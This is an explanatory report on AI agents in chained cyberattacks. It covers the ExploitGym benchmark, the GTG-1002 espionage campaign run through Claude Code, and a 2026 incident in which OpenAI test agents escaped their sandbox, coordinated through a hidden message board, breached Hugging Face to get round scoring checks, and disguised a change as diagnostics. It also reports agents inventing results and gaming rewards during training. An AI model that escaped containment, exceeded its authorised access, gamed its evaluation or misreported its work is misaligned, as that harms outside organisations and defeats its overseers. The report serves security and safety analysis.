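Some steps in a chain require an attacker to turn a known bug into control of a program, which can be difficult even for experts. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill with 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The agent gets the source code, a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to find a way to run code with rights it should not have. To prove success, it must fetch a secret, and another AI agent checks that it used the flaw in the task.

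When the benchmark came out in May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, or 17%, and GPT-5.5 solved 120, or 13%. For these runs, the researchers had turned off standard defences such as the random placement of a program's data in memory. When they turned the defences on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved, Mythos Preview solved 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120.

Scores have risen quickly since then. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber reached 48.5%, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). That would be about 435 tasks on the full set. The score is comparable with those from May only if OpenAI kept the same time limit and settings. OpenAI gives the model only to approved security researchers. Its general model, GPT-6 Astra, scores 100% on ExploitBench, a separate test of similar skills, according to OpenAI's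 *GPT-6 Astra*.

ExploitGym offers some evidence about chains, because attackers often have to build up control of a program gradually. In one task, GPT-5.4 started with a bug that crashed the developers' test version of a JavaScript engine but caused only a harmless error message in the ordinary version. The agent used the bug to read a little memory it should not have seen, then to read much more, and finally to run its own code. An analyst who saw only the error message could reasonably have given this bug a low score. But the researchers had turned the defences off for this attack, and GPT-5.4 failed when they turned them back on.

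The agents also sometimes used a different flaw from the one they had been given. Mythos Preview did so in 69 of the 226 tasks in which it fetched the secret, and GPT-5.5 in 90 of 210. Usually the agent had found a more useful flaw nearby, but occasionally it rejected the assigned flaw as unusable and searched the program for another.

The researchers choose a single target in advance, so the agent does not have to explore a company's network, guess which system a stolen password might open or avoid detection. An agent could score 100% and still not get from the holiday calendar to the payroll database. The benchmark also covers only programming errors that let an attacker run code, whereas the attacks on ServiceNow and Cline relied heavily on excessive permissions and shared credentials. An agent with a higher score can complete some steps of an attack more easily, but The Last Ones and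 Zero Energy are much better tests of whether it can connect them.

ExploitGym may understate what the models could do, since each had only one attempt at a task. In a longer test with a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the first two hours. The results may also overstate what the models can do in ordinary use, because the researchers had special access to versions without the usual safety filters. When they restored OpenAI's filters and used their standard instructions, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an attack on any task. In July 2026, an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face began during ExploitGym runs.

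### Models that anyone can download

Safety filters work only while the developer controls access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it where the developer cannot monitor it.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The group's *Open-weight models* ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, highest among open-weight models on an index that combines several cyber tests. In July, AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The two estimates use different tests and models, so they don't show that the gap widened in the autumn.

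AISI found a larger gap between open-weight and closed models on its ranges than on short tasks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a particular skill or was worse at keeping a long plan going. The next open-weight model did better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched Mythos 5, a closed model released in June, on three new ranges with stronger security. Moonshot released Kimi's weights five months later, in November. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range.

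OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If open-weight models remain six to seven months behind, one will match Astra around May or June 2027, and its users will be able to run it without the safeguards that OpenAI applies. This is a simple extrapolation, and Epoch AI's index measures more than long attacks, so an open-weight model could match Astra on a range like Zero Energy earlier or later than that.

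Weaker models are already useful to attackers. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes became public but before users received them. NotPetya spread partly because many companies had not installed an available fix, but in the Firefox tests, even users who installed every update immediately would have been exposed for a time.

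### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes real attacks carried out mostly by an AI agent. Anthropic detected them in mid-September and attributed them with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies around the world.

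The operators built software to direct Claude and connect it to hacking tools. They divided the attacks into small tasks that each looked less suspicious than the whole, and told Claude it was running defensive security tests. Claude then looked for weaknesses, exploited them, collected credentials and moved on to other systems, according to MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods. Claude also sorted through the data it found. An agent therefore went through all the main stages of an attack chain against real organisations nine months before *AgentCyberRange* reported that agents struggled with long chains.

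Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to go from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take. Even if every target needed six decisions, people would have made only 180 across all 30 targets.

But the percentage is a poor measure of how independent the agent was, because people can do very little of the work and still be necessary for it to succeed. The operators chose the targets, built the system that kept Claude on task, and made the decisions that could most easily have ruined an attack.

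Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, up to four according to The Wall Street Journal, or about 13% of the targets. Anthropic also found that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, such as by reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. An invented result can do more harm to a chain than an open failure, because the agent may spend hours on later steps that depend on it. The operators therefore had to check Claude's claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. On a range like Zero Energy, an agent cannot pass with a false claim, because the testers know what the right password data looks like.

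Several security researchers doubted the account. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, meaning the network addresses and other traces that let defenders search their own logs for the same attackers. He also thought existing defences would detect the tools, which were mostly ordinary open-source programs. Dan Tentler, of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more cooperation from the models than everyone else.

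Anthropic first wrote that the agent made thousands of requests per second. The day after publication, it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. It said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, but it named no victims. Outsiders therefore cannot check the 80% to 90% figure, which depends on Anthropic's reading of its own records, or find out how much damage the successful intrusions did.

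Beaumont's point about the tools is convincing, but it does not count against the claim that an agent was using them. Results from The Last Ones and Zero Energy have since greatly weakened Tentler's doubt about the models' abilities, although the testers there did not have to trick anyone. Anthropic sells AI models and security products, so it has an interest in showing that its agent is powerful and that the company can catch misuse. The false reports and the low success rate are more believable because they make the product look worse.

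The campaign reached many organisations because the operators attacked them in parallel, and Anthropic did not report that a break-in at one victim gave access to another. The campaign is therefore not evidence of a level 3 failure. A successful intrusion may have reached level 1, but only if the attackers gained control of most of an organisation, and nothing published shows whether they did.

Anthropic could ban the attackers' accounts because Claude ran on servers it controlled. It could not have done so if they had used a downloaded model. In September 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of security fixes that software makers were issuing. Martin (2026) then reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by 24 November the NCSC had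 seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency blamed the easy availability of attack software that people can combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones, and none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new.

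## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents broke in to look for anything on Hugging Face's servers that might help them pass the test. No person chose the target or approved the riskiest steps, whereas people did both in the GTG-1002 campaign.

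The intrusion left fuller records on both sides than most attacks do. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had done it, said so publicly the next day and published a technical report in August. It also let three outside researchers read the agents' messages and reasoning: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

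### One attacker or seven hundred?

The accounts seem to disagree about how many agents attacked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed more than 17,000 recorded events to a single "autonomous AI agent system". Its later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), raised the count to about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters and still referred to "the agent". But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 700 agents in the attack and about 1,200 that used an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) overstates the number on the board as thousands, although OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the test.

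The figures are compatible because they measure different things. Hugging Face recovered the actions it reported mostly from logs on an outside machine that the agents used as a base. In those logs, the attack looked like the work of one intruder with one set of tools. Wijk and colleagues worked from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, and counted each run of a model on one test task as an agent. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

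The average of about 25 actions per agent (17,600 actions divided by 700 agents) is not a fair one, because Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover and started its count on 9 July, two days before the agents got any data out of its servers. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 4,914 of the actions, or 28%, took place in the first two days, and 7,677 took place on 11 July. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Forlini's (2026) *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

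The outside investigation has its own weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices to study transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens each, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, using about $400,000 worth of free access. The same model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report, though they write that the report notes any removal important to their conclusions. The figure of 1,200 agents is fairly reliable because it comes from a simple text search, but the findings about the agents' goals depend much more on the model's judgement.

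### From a package store to Hugging Face's clusters

The first weakness was a service that the agents shared. OpenAI ran each agent in a separate environment, but the agents needed to install software packages, so it gave them access to its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that fetches and stores packages. Many agents logged in with the same credential. In May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the notes and added more. They didn't need to exploit a flaw to do this, because the credential let them write to the store as well as read from it.

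By 26 June, agents had found a flaw that let them use the shared credential to gain administrator rights, and had used those rights to create a permanent account. OpenAI discovered this on 5 July. It rebuilt the service, deleted the messages and stopped giving new agents the shared credential, but the agents had a new message board within three days of the rebuild. On 8 July, agents got out of the test environment and reached the public internet.

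They then took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left accessible without a login. The agents used it as their outside base, and Hugging Face later recovered the logs from it. Modal's own platform was not breached. The agents also used credentials that other people had accidentally published. On 10 July, one agent found 14 tokens belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset, checked that they allowed uploads and posted them on the message board. Losing one of these tokens would normally affect only its owner.

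The tokens mattered because of the third weakness, Hugging Face's unsafe handling of uploaded datasets. When someone uploads a dataset, Hugging Face servers called workers open it to show a preview. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a worker return its private files, including credentials for the company's production systems. Less than half an hour later, those credentials were on the message board. That afternoon, another agent used a different weakness in the same process to make a worker run commands. Agents eventually ran commands on 41 workers.

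The workers had broader rights than they needed for previewing datasets. From one of them, an agent took full control of the machine underneath. Using a worker's own account, it also read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of machines run as one system. With that secret, it could list about 54 destinations, though OpenAI does not say that the agents entered all of them. By early on 12 July, under 13 hours after the first command on a single worker, the agents had administrator-level access across several clusters. On one cluster an agent could view everything an administrator could, but not change it, while on others agents could start highly privileged programs.

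The last weakness was that stolen keys stayed valid for more than a day. On the evening of 11 July, the agents found a key to Hugging Face's private network and another to its stored source code. They connected their outside base to the private network more than 26 hours later and began downloading source code about two hours after that. Keys that expired after an hour would have been useless by then, although agents still in control of a worker might have been able to get new ones.

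#### How the agents divided the work

Different agents carried out different steps of the chain, so no single agent had to complete it. One found the user tokens, many reproduced the trick that made a worker return its files, another was the first to run commands on a worker, and others took on separate parts of the network. One GPT-5.6 agent used a production credential it had picked up from the message board to read ten protected rows of a dataset, without carrying out any of the earlier steps that made this possible.

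An attacker who can save progress after a failure needs far fewer attempts than one who must start over. The message board saved an agent's progress even after that agent was gone. An agent near the end of its budget could also pass its notes to another agent with the same task and more time left. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, however long it ran.

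The agents also developed rules for working together. They assigned tasks, asked each other to hold off from shared systems and gave others time to object before a risky step. The rules didn't always work. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in, most of them within hours of the first success.

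### What the agents took

The agents downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's source code and some internal data. According to the company's timeline, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seem to be connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test. The largest file OpenAI describes was a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account. The agents also read some technical records of customers' searches. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, and it checked that its published software was clean.

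The agents collected far more access than they used. Hugging Face's first notice mentioned "several credentials". OpenAI's report, published six weeks later, lists credentials for Hugging Face's production database, internal messaging system and several cloud accounts, as well as dozens of keys to other companies' services. OpenAI does not report that the agents used those keys, but an attacker could have tried them.

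The agents came closest to reaching Hugging Face's users on 13 July. They changed a private source code repository and opened a draft proposal, which triggered the company's automatic build process and ran a small program from the agents. Wijk and colleagues note that the agent described the draft as temporary diagnostics, apparently to make it look harmless. The change never became part of a release. If it had, the agents could have reached many customers through one product, as the makers of NotPetya did.

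The intrusion was a level 3 failure because the agents went from OpenAI's systems into Hugging Face through a Modal customer's program and other people's accounts. Forlini reports that OpenAI, in an update to its first announcement, confirmed that its models had broken into four accounts on four services in total. Within Hugging Face, the agents' access was wide enough for a level 1 failure, but the harm was mostly stolen code and data and the work of cleaning up.

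That was largely because destroying things would not have helped the agents. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Forlini that whenever the agent asked a cloud service to do something destructive, it asked only for a simulation. One of the agents in the transcripts realised that a stolen key would let it restart or delete working servers, and decided not to. A criminal with the same access could have deleted or encrypted the servers.

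#### Where the agents were stopped

Ordinary permissions did stop one agent. A copy of GPT-5.6 repeated the attack on another worker and obtained temporary credentials for the machine that worker ran on. These let it look up information about the machine and the program running there, but Hugging Face's system refused its requests for a wider list of what was on the cluster and then for stored secrets.

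The agents that got further had used a different account, a worker's account that could read the secret for the access tool. The first account had roughly the rights it needed, so a security team that checked only that one would have correctly concluded that an intruder could do little with it. The worker's account had too many rights, and the attack succeeded because the agents had enough tries to find it.

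The attack had already slowed sharply by the time Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Around 1.30 a.m. UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board had stopped running at the same moment, including all of the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs. They found no sign that anyone did this to protect Hugging Face. The remaining agents went on to download the source code. No one can say how much further the stopped agents would have gone.

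Hugging Face's own AI tools first spotted the attack among its security alerts. When staff tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, including Anthropic's, the models' safety filters blocked much of the work because the logs were full of attack commands. The staff instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own servers, and it did in hours the analysis that would usually take days.

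### Why agents attacked a company to pass a test

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests. Some of these are probably impossible, because not every bug gives an attacker a way to take control of a program. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from these 198. Each was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700.

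OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and it rarely gave up. When the intended route failed, the agents looked for others. The longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to find the message board and join in.

OpenAI and Hugging Face describe the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues found a slightly different motive. Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret that proves success on any task. But they had read that ExploitGym checks whether an agent used the assigned flaw, and they expected to fail that check. Many hoped to learn from Hugging Face's servers how the scoring worked so that they could get around it.

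Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model classified the motives, and the researchers did not have time to check its work closely, so the exact numbers are unreliable. It is more believable that most agents wanted to understand the scoring, because many had already concluded that their tasks had no solution to steal. Hugging Face could see what the agents did but not their reasoning, so it would have had difficulty telling the two motives apart.

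OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents expected, so the agents could have cheated and passed every task without the break-in, by submitting the secret they had already worked out.

The agents' training had probably encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI searched its training records and found an agent that had to publish a post with a particular time on it, using a program that couldn't set the time. The agent took full control of its machine, changed the time and got its reward. This kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks they carried the habit over to other channels.

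OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. Events in May make it look less rare. By then, agents doing unrelated work had built a message board, reached the internet and used exposed Hugging Face tokens to create a repository. At least two of their tasks were also impossible, because OpenAI had accidentally left out files they needed. Anyone who runs a very large number of tasks will include some that are impossible.

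Many agents recognised that they were doing something they weren't supposed to do. One wrote that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope", but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were attacking them too. A few held back. One agent decided that the uploaded datasets were malicious and stayed out of the attack. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, and an agent vetoed the request because it considered this a form of manipulation. The veto held, but the agents kept breaking into servers. A handful considered telling a human what was happening, but none did.

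### The warnings that OpenAI missed

Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI's report does not describe what the team did in response.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. This diagnosis was correct and came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

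By then the agents were administrators of Artifactory, and they remained so for another week. They used the service so heavily that it went down late on 4 July, and OpenAI started a fuller investigation only when it tried to restore the service. It found the unauthorised account, reported the flaw to JFrog and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the significance of the message board "was not apparent" to the leaders in charge of incident response at that time. At least two groups of employees had already seen the board, but the people deciding whether to restart the tests either did not learn what those employees knew or were not persuaded by it.

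The response addressed the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, but not their habit of looking for ways around restrictions or the fact that they all still shared one service. OpenAI restarted the tests with agents that, according to its report, had been trained while the first board was in use.

OpenAI then failed to notice the attack itself. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. An alert on 19 July about a separate attack, this one on OpenAI, led it to the truth. Agents had gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's clusters and read 956 stored secrets. In one run, they got back into Artifactory with a stolen signing key that earlier agents had left where any agent could read it. Staff tracing this attack found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face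 to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two, and the companies realised they were investigating the same intruder.

OpenAI has since expanded a system in which AI models read agents' reasoning and alert staff to signs of misconduct. It says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But staff received an alert on 27 June, understood it and let the run continue. Under a new rule, teams should pause the flagged activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and this rule may matter more than the extra alerts.

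### Was the cause the agents or the environment?

OpenAI's report says that agents can combine flaws, stolen logins and ordinary permissions into attack routes that a security team might miss if it looked at each weakness on its own. But it also says that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules" of security intrusions, and that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication are as important as ever.

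Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, accepts only the second. Horatau, who writes as a security engineer, calls the incident "a major security operational failure rather than an AI capability result". OpenAI took a model trained to find flaws, told it to be persistent and put it in an environment where every agent could reach a service connected to the internet. Security engineers have known for decades that programs escape from closed environments, so browser makers, for example, limit what an escaped program can reach. Horatau argues that most of what OpenAI presents as the agents' ability came partly from the environment it ran them in. For example, the agents could coordinate because OpenAI had given them somewhere to write.

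Horatau is right about the start of the chain. If the agents had not shared a service, they would have had no message board there, and an agent that found a way out would have had much more trouble telling the others. The staff who let the run continue on 27 June made an ordinary mistake, which would have been just as serious with a human intruder. But Horatau seems to have misread the sequence when he blames the cleanup after the first compromise for leaving behind the key that agents used on 19 July. OpenAI dates the theft of that key to 13 July, a week after the cleanup. More likely, nobody had noticed the second compromise, so nobody cleaned up after it.

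His argument explains much less of what happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI did not design those servers, and the agents got from one worker to several clusters in less than 13 hours over a weekend. Hugging Face had weaknesses of its own, such as workers with broad rights, but Horatau himself says that most medium-sized organisations would recognise such failures in their own systems. If so, agents like these could probably get deep into many of them.

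The agents also found previously unknown flaws. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* confirms that OpenAI's models discovered and used "chained vulnerabilities" to get out. Willison (2026) points out that JFrog's notes for its updated version list eight numbered flaws credited to OpenAI's staff, though the agents may not have used all of them. Several of the flaws in Artifactory were serious zero-days, including one that gave an ordinary user administrator rights and another that let agents run code on the service. The weakness that let an uploaded dataset run commands at Hugging Face was also serious, and these flaws would probably rate high or critical under the usual scoring rules. A weaker model in the same badly designed environment might have left notes in Artifactory and got no further.

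The incident only partly shows small flaws adding up to a large failure, because serious flaws got the agents through the hardest barriers. Between those barriers, the agents relied on a shared login, tokens that strangers had left in public, an unprotected program at Modal, excessive permissions and keys that did not expire. Most of these would never receive a severity score. These weaknesses were also spread across several organisations, so no security team could have examined the whole path in advance, even with an attack graph of its own network. This is the best support for OpenAI's claim about separate assessment.

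Hugging Face takes a position between the two, writing in its timeline, which Willison quotes, that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". According to Willison, the company's staff note that a human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses, but not as fast. Agents can test more paths and replace failed ones more quickly, and they leave defenders with more evidence to read. This fits the record, since most of the actions failed but the attack still succeeded.

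Axios reports that researchers do not think better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The new message board in July supports this view, because the agents found another way to communicate soon after OpenAI removed the first. Horatau could reply that OpenAI had rebuilt the same arrangement and left the agents sharing one service. The July repair does not show whether a well-isolated environment would have contained the agents, because OpenAI had not yet built one.

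OpenAI and Horatau also have different incentives. An account that emphasises the agents' abilities advertises OpenAI's models and is less embarrassing for the company than one about its employees ignoring an alert. To its credit, OpenAI published the dates and details that Horatau uses against it. The stakes are partly legal. Schneier on Security asks why nobody is prosecuting OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, given that the Morris worm was also an experiment that escaped.

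### The same models with safeguards on

OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for the test so it could measure the most the models could do. The version of GPT-5.6 that customers use has several layers of protection that these agents lacked. One layer blocks dangerous cyber tasks before the model starts them, and OpenAI says this layer would have flagged the agents' work on high-risk ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI used the research model only internally.

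After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks systems outside its assigned task. When OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' agents run with, the rate fell by more than 99%. OpenAI also tried using a second model to check an agent's actions when they need extra permission. In a set of runs from the incident, this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run.

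These results are encouraging but preliminary. OpenAI says the rate "can" drop that far, but does not give the original rate, the number of runs, or the models it tested. It also built the test after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

A hundredfold drop would also matter less for a large group of agents than for one. If it had applied to the attack on Hugging Face, about seven of the 700 agents would still have taken part. With far fewer tries, they might well have failed. But a single agent found the user tokens and the way to read a worker's files, and most of the others joined only after it had shown that the method worked.

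## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The agents that broke into Hugging Face chose nearly every step themselves, whereas a person or a fixed program did so in most of the other cases. The table compares nine cases and leaves out the simulated networks, where no real organisation was at risk.

| Case | Each flaw alone | What joined them | Who chose the next step | Lasting access | Speed | Reach | Demonstrated or happened |
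|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Two serious bugs, weak passwords | Trusted logins, reused passwords | Its author, in advance | Repeated reinfection | Across the US within hours | Levels 2 and 3 | Happened |
| NotPetya, 2017 | One critical bug, already fixed by its maker | Software updates, stolen passwords | People, then a fixed program | Back door for weeks | Months to prepare, seconds to spread | Levels 1, 2 and 3 | Happened |
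| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | First weakness unknown | Stored customer tokens | People using scripts | Guest user, long-lived tokens | 139 days to reach customers' data | Levels 2 and 3 | Happened |
| BodySnatcher, 2025 | Minimal, in the finder's view | Shared secret, agent that could create any record | The researcher | New administrator account | Not published | Level 2 exposure | Demonstrated |
| ServiceNow support ticket, 2025 | Intended behaviour, in the maker's view | Agents able to call each other | The researcher, with some choices left to the agents | None in the main test | Not published | Level 1 exposure | Demonstrated |
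| Google Dialogflow, 2025 | Permission to edit one agent | Environment shared by several agents | The researchers | Altered software kept running | Not published | Exposure of part of one organisation | Demonstrated |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Not published | Credentials found on the way | Mostly an agent, with people at key points | Not published | Often several requests a second | Many victims, no reported spread between them | Happened |
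| Cline, 2026 | Vandalism and a larger bill | Shared cache, publishing token | A person, in advance | Token that survived the clean-up | 20 days from bug report to release | Level 2, little damage | Happened |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Several serious bugs, many minor weaknesses | Shared package store, leaked tokens, broad rights | Agents | Rebuilt message board, keys valid for over a day | Under 13 hours from one worker to several clusters | Level 3 | Happened |

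The links between the flaws were mostly logins, updates, tokens and shared services, which somebody had usually set up for a good reason. Hardly any were bugs, which is why severity scores are a poor guide to chains.

The attacks also did not get more damaging as AI became more involved. NotPetya, which used no AI, did by far the most harm and spread faster than any agent in the table. An agent chose most of the steps in only two cases. At Cline and in both ServiceNow attacks, a person had worked out the chain beforehand, and the victim's agent followed the instructions it was given.

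### Have agents created a new kind of failure?

Some researchers think small application flaws can become systemic failures when agents chain actions. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) calls this semantic privilege escalation: an agent has permission for each tool call it makes, but the calls' combined effect goes beyond what the permissions were intended to allow. Chu adds that the agent exploits no software flaw, and that a system which checks permissions one call at a time cannot detect the problem.

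*What is Semantic Privilege Escalation?*, by the software company JumpCloud, describes an agent that combines basic staff records with company-wide finance data. Suppose an employee is allowed to see who works in a team and what the team costs each month, but not what anyone earns. If one person leaves and the monthly cost falls from £12,500 to £8,500, an agent with access to both sets of records can report that the person earned £4,000 a month. People who publish statistics have worried about this kind of inference for decades, but an agent can make it without anyone planning it.

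Obsidian Security's *Confused Deputy* traces the older confused deputy problem to Norm Hardy, who described it in 1988, the year of the Morris worm. In Hardy's example, a user gets a compiler, a program that prepares code to run, to overwrite a billing file that the user has no right to change. A single action is enough to do this, whereas semantic privilege escalation needs at least two but does not need an attacker.

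In practice the two overlap heavily. In the support ticket attack on ServiceNow, the administrator had the right to read the restricted ticket and to change the attacker's ticket, and only the combination leaked anything. The attack therefore fits Chu's definition well, but it was also a confused deputy attack. *Conflux* (2026), a paper on permissions for agents, says that an action escalates privilege if anyone who influenced it lacked permission for that action. By this test, the attack escalated privilege as soon as the agent read the restricted ticket, because the attacker's text led the agent to read it and the attacker had no permission to do so. The escalation could therefore have been identified at that step, without examining the whole sequence.

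BodySnatcher is a worse fit for the new category because granting administrator rights to a stranger's account was harmful by itself. The *Conflux* test would probably have missed the attack too, because the platform had recorded the administrator as the person making the request.

A really new category would have to cover cases in which everyone involved has permission for every step, as in the salary example. Only one link in the nine cases comes close. OpenAI's agents used permissions they already had to talk to each other through the package store, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and no outsider had tricked them. Even this depends on whether a permission that nobody had thought about counts as authorisation. The agents then exploited real software flaws, which Chu's definition excludes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they used one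 of these flaws to make the package store send requests to the internet on their behalf. This made the store a confused deputy, although it is an ordinary program with no language model.

Chu's definition also depends on what somebody intended, and companies rarely write that down in full. *SkillScope* (2026) notes that the same action can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which any action the user's request did not require counts as escalation. But under that rule, an agent that opened one unnecessary file would have escalated its privileges. The same paper assumes that agents overstep only when hostile text from outside leads them to, but OpenAI's agents overstepped without such text within months of the paper's publication in January 2026.

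*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a slower version of the problem, in which successive small changes each pass review but together give an agent more authority than intended. None of the nine cases happened this way.

A better argument for novelty is that agents replace people who used their judgement. In an attack on Meta's support assistant, a stranger redirected the recovery email for a celebrity's account, and the assistant had permission for each operation. *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* argues that a human support worker would have become suspicious and refused, and that companies have long relied on this discretion without writing it into their software. The case of Cline's bug tracker supports the argument, since no maintainer would install a program because of an instruction in the title of a bug report.

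But people in support jobs also fall for such requests, and the weakness is the same. The security firm Quarkslab describes it as an authorisation flaw that appears when tools carry out a model's requests without checking them. On this evidence, agents have made an old failure easier to cause and repeat, and the new category is useful mainly for cases that have not yet led to a known disaster.

### Do agents amplify old failures?

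Agents might make familiar attacks more dangerous by trying more paths, adapting when one fails and carrying results from one step to the next. The Hugging Face intrusion supports all three parts of this claim.

On 11 July, the busiest day, the agents averaged about one recorded attempt every 11 seconds, based on noze's daily totals. In passages from its timeline quoted by the blogger skybrian, Hugging Face writes that the attempts together covered enough possibilities to find a working chain, rather than relying on one clever exploit, and that the thousands of failures hid the path that succeeded. Failures therefore helped the attacker here, although they could also hurt an attacker by raising alarms, as in the toy calculation at the start.

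The agents also adapted. When OpenAI took away the credential that had let them leave files in the package store, the agents put their messages in folder names.

The message board let agents build on each other's results, but it also caused problems. In one message quoted by OpenAI, an agent complains that others have ignored its requests to pause and are blocking its work. The board also let agents pressure each other. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

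In an update to its account, JFrog says the full chain of events in the Hugging Face intrusion took 3 million hours on GPUs, the chips that run language models. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $6 million, compared with $168 for a typical successful run on AISI's Zero Energy range. JFrog does not explain what its figure covers, and much of the computing may have gone to the test tasks rather than the attack. Even so, the intrusion is poor evidence that such an attack is cheap. Zero Energy is better evidence, although its network was smaller and had no security team.

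GTG-1002 gives mixed support. The agent attacked many organisations with little human attention, but few of the intrusions succeeded, and results it invented interfered with later steps. A second case suggests that agents can greatly increase what one person can do. According to the wiki entry *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, a single operator used two AI platforms to attack nine Mexican government targets in about seven weeks, and an operation of this size used to require a team.

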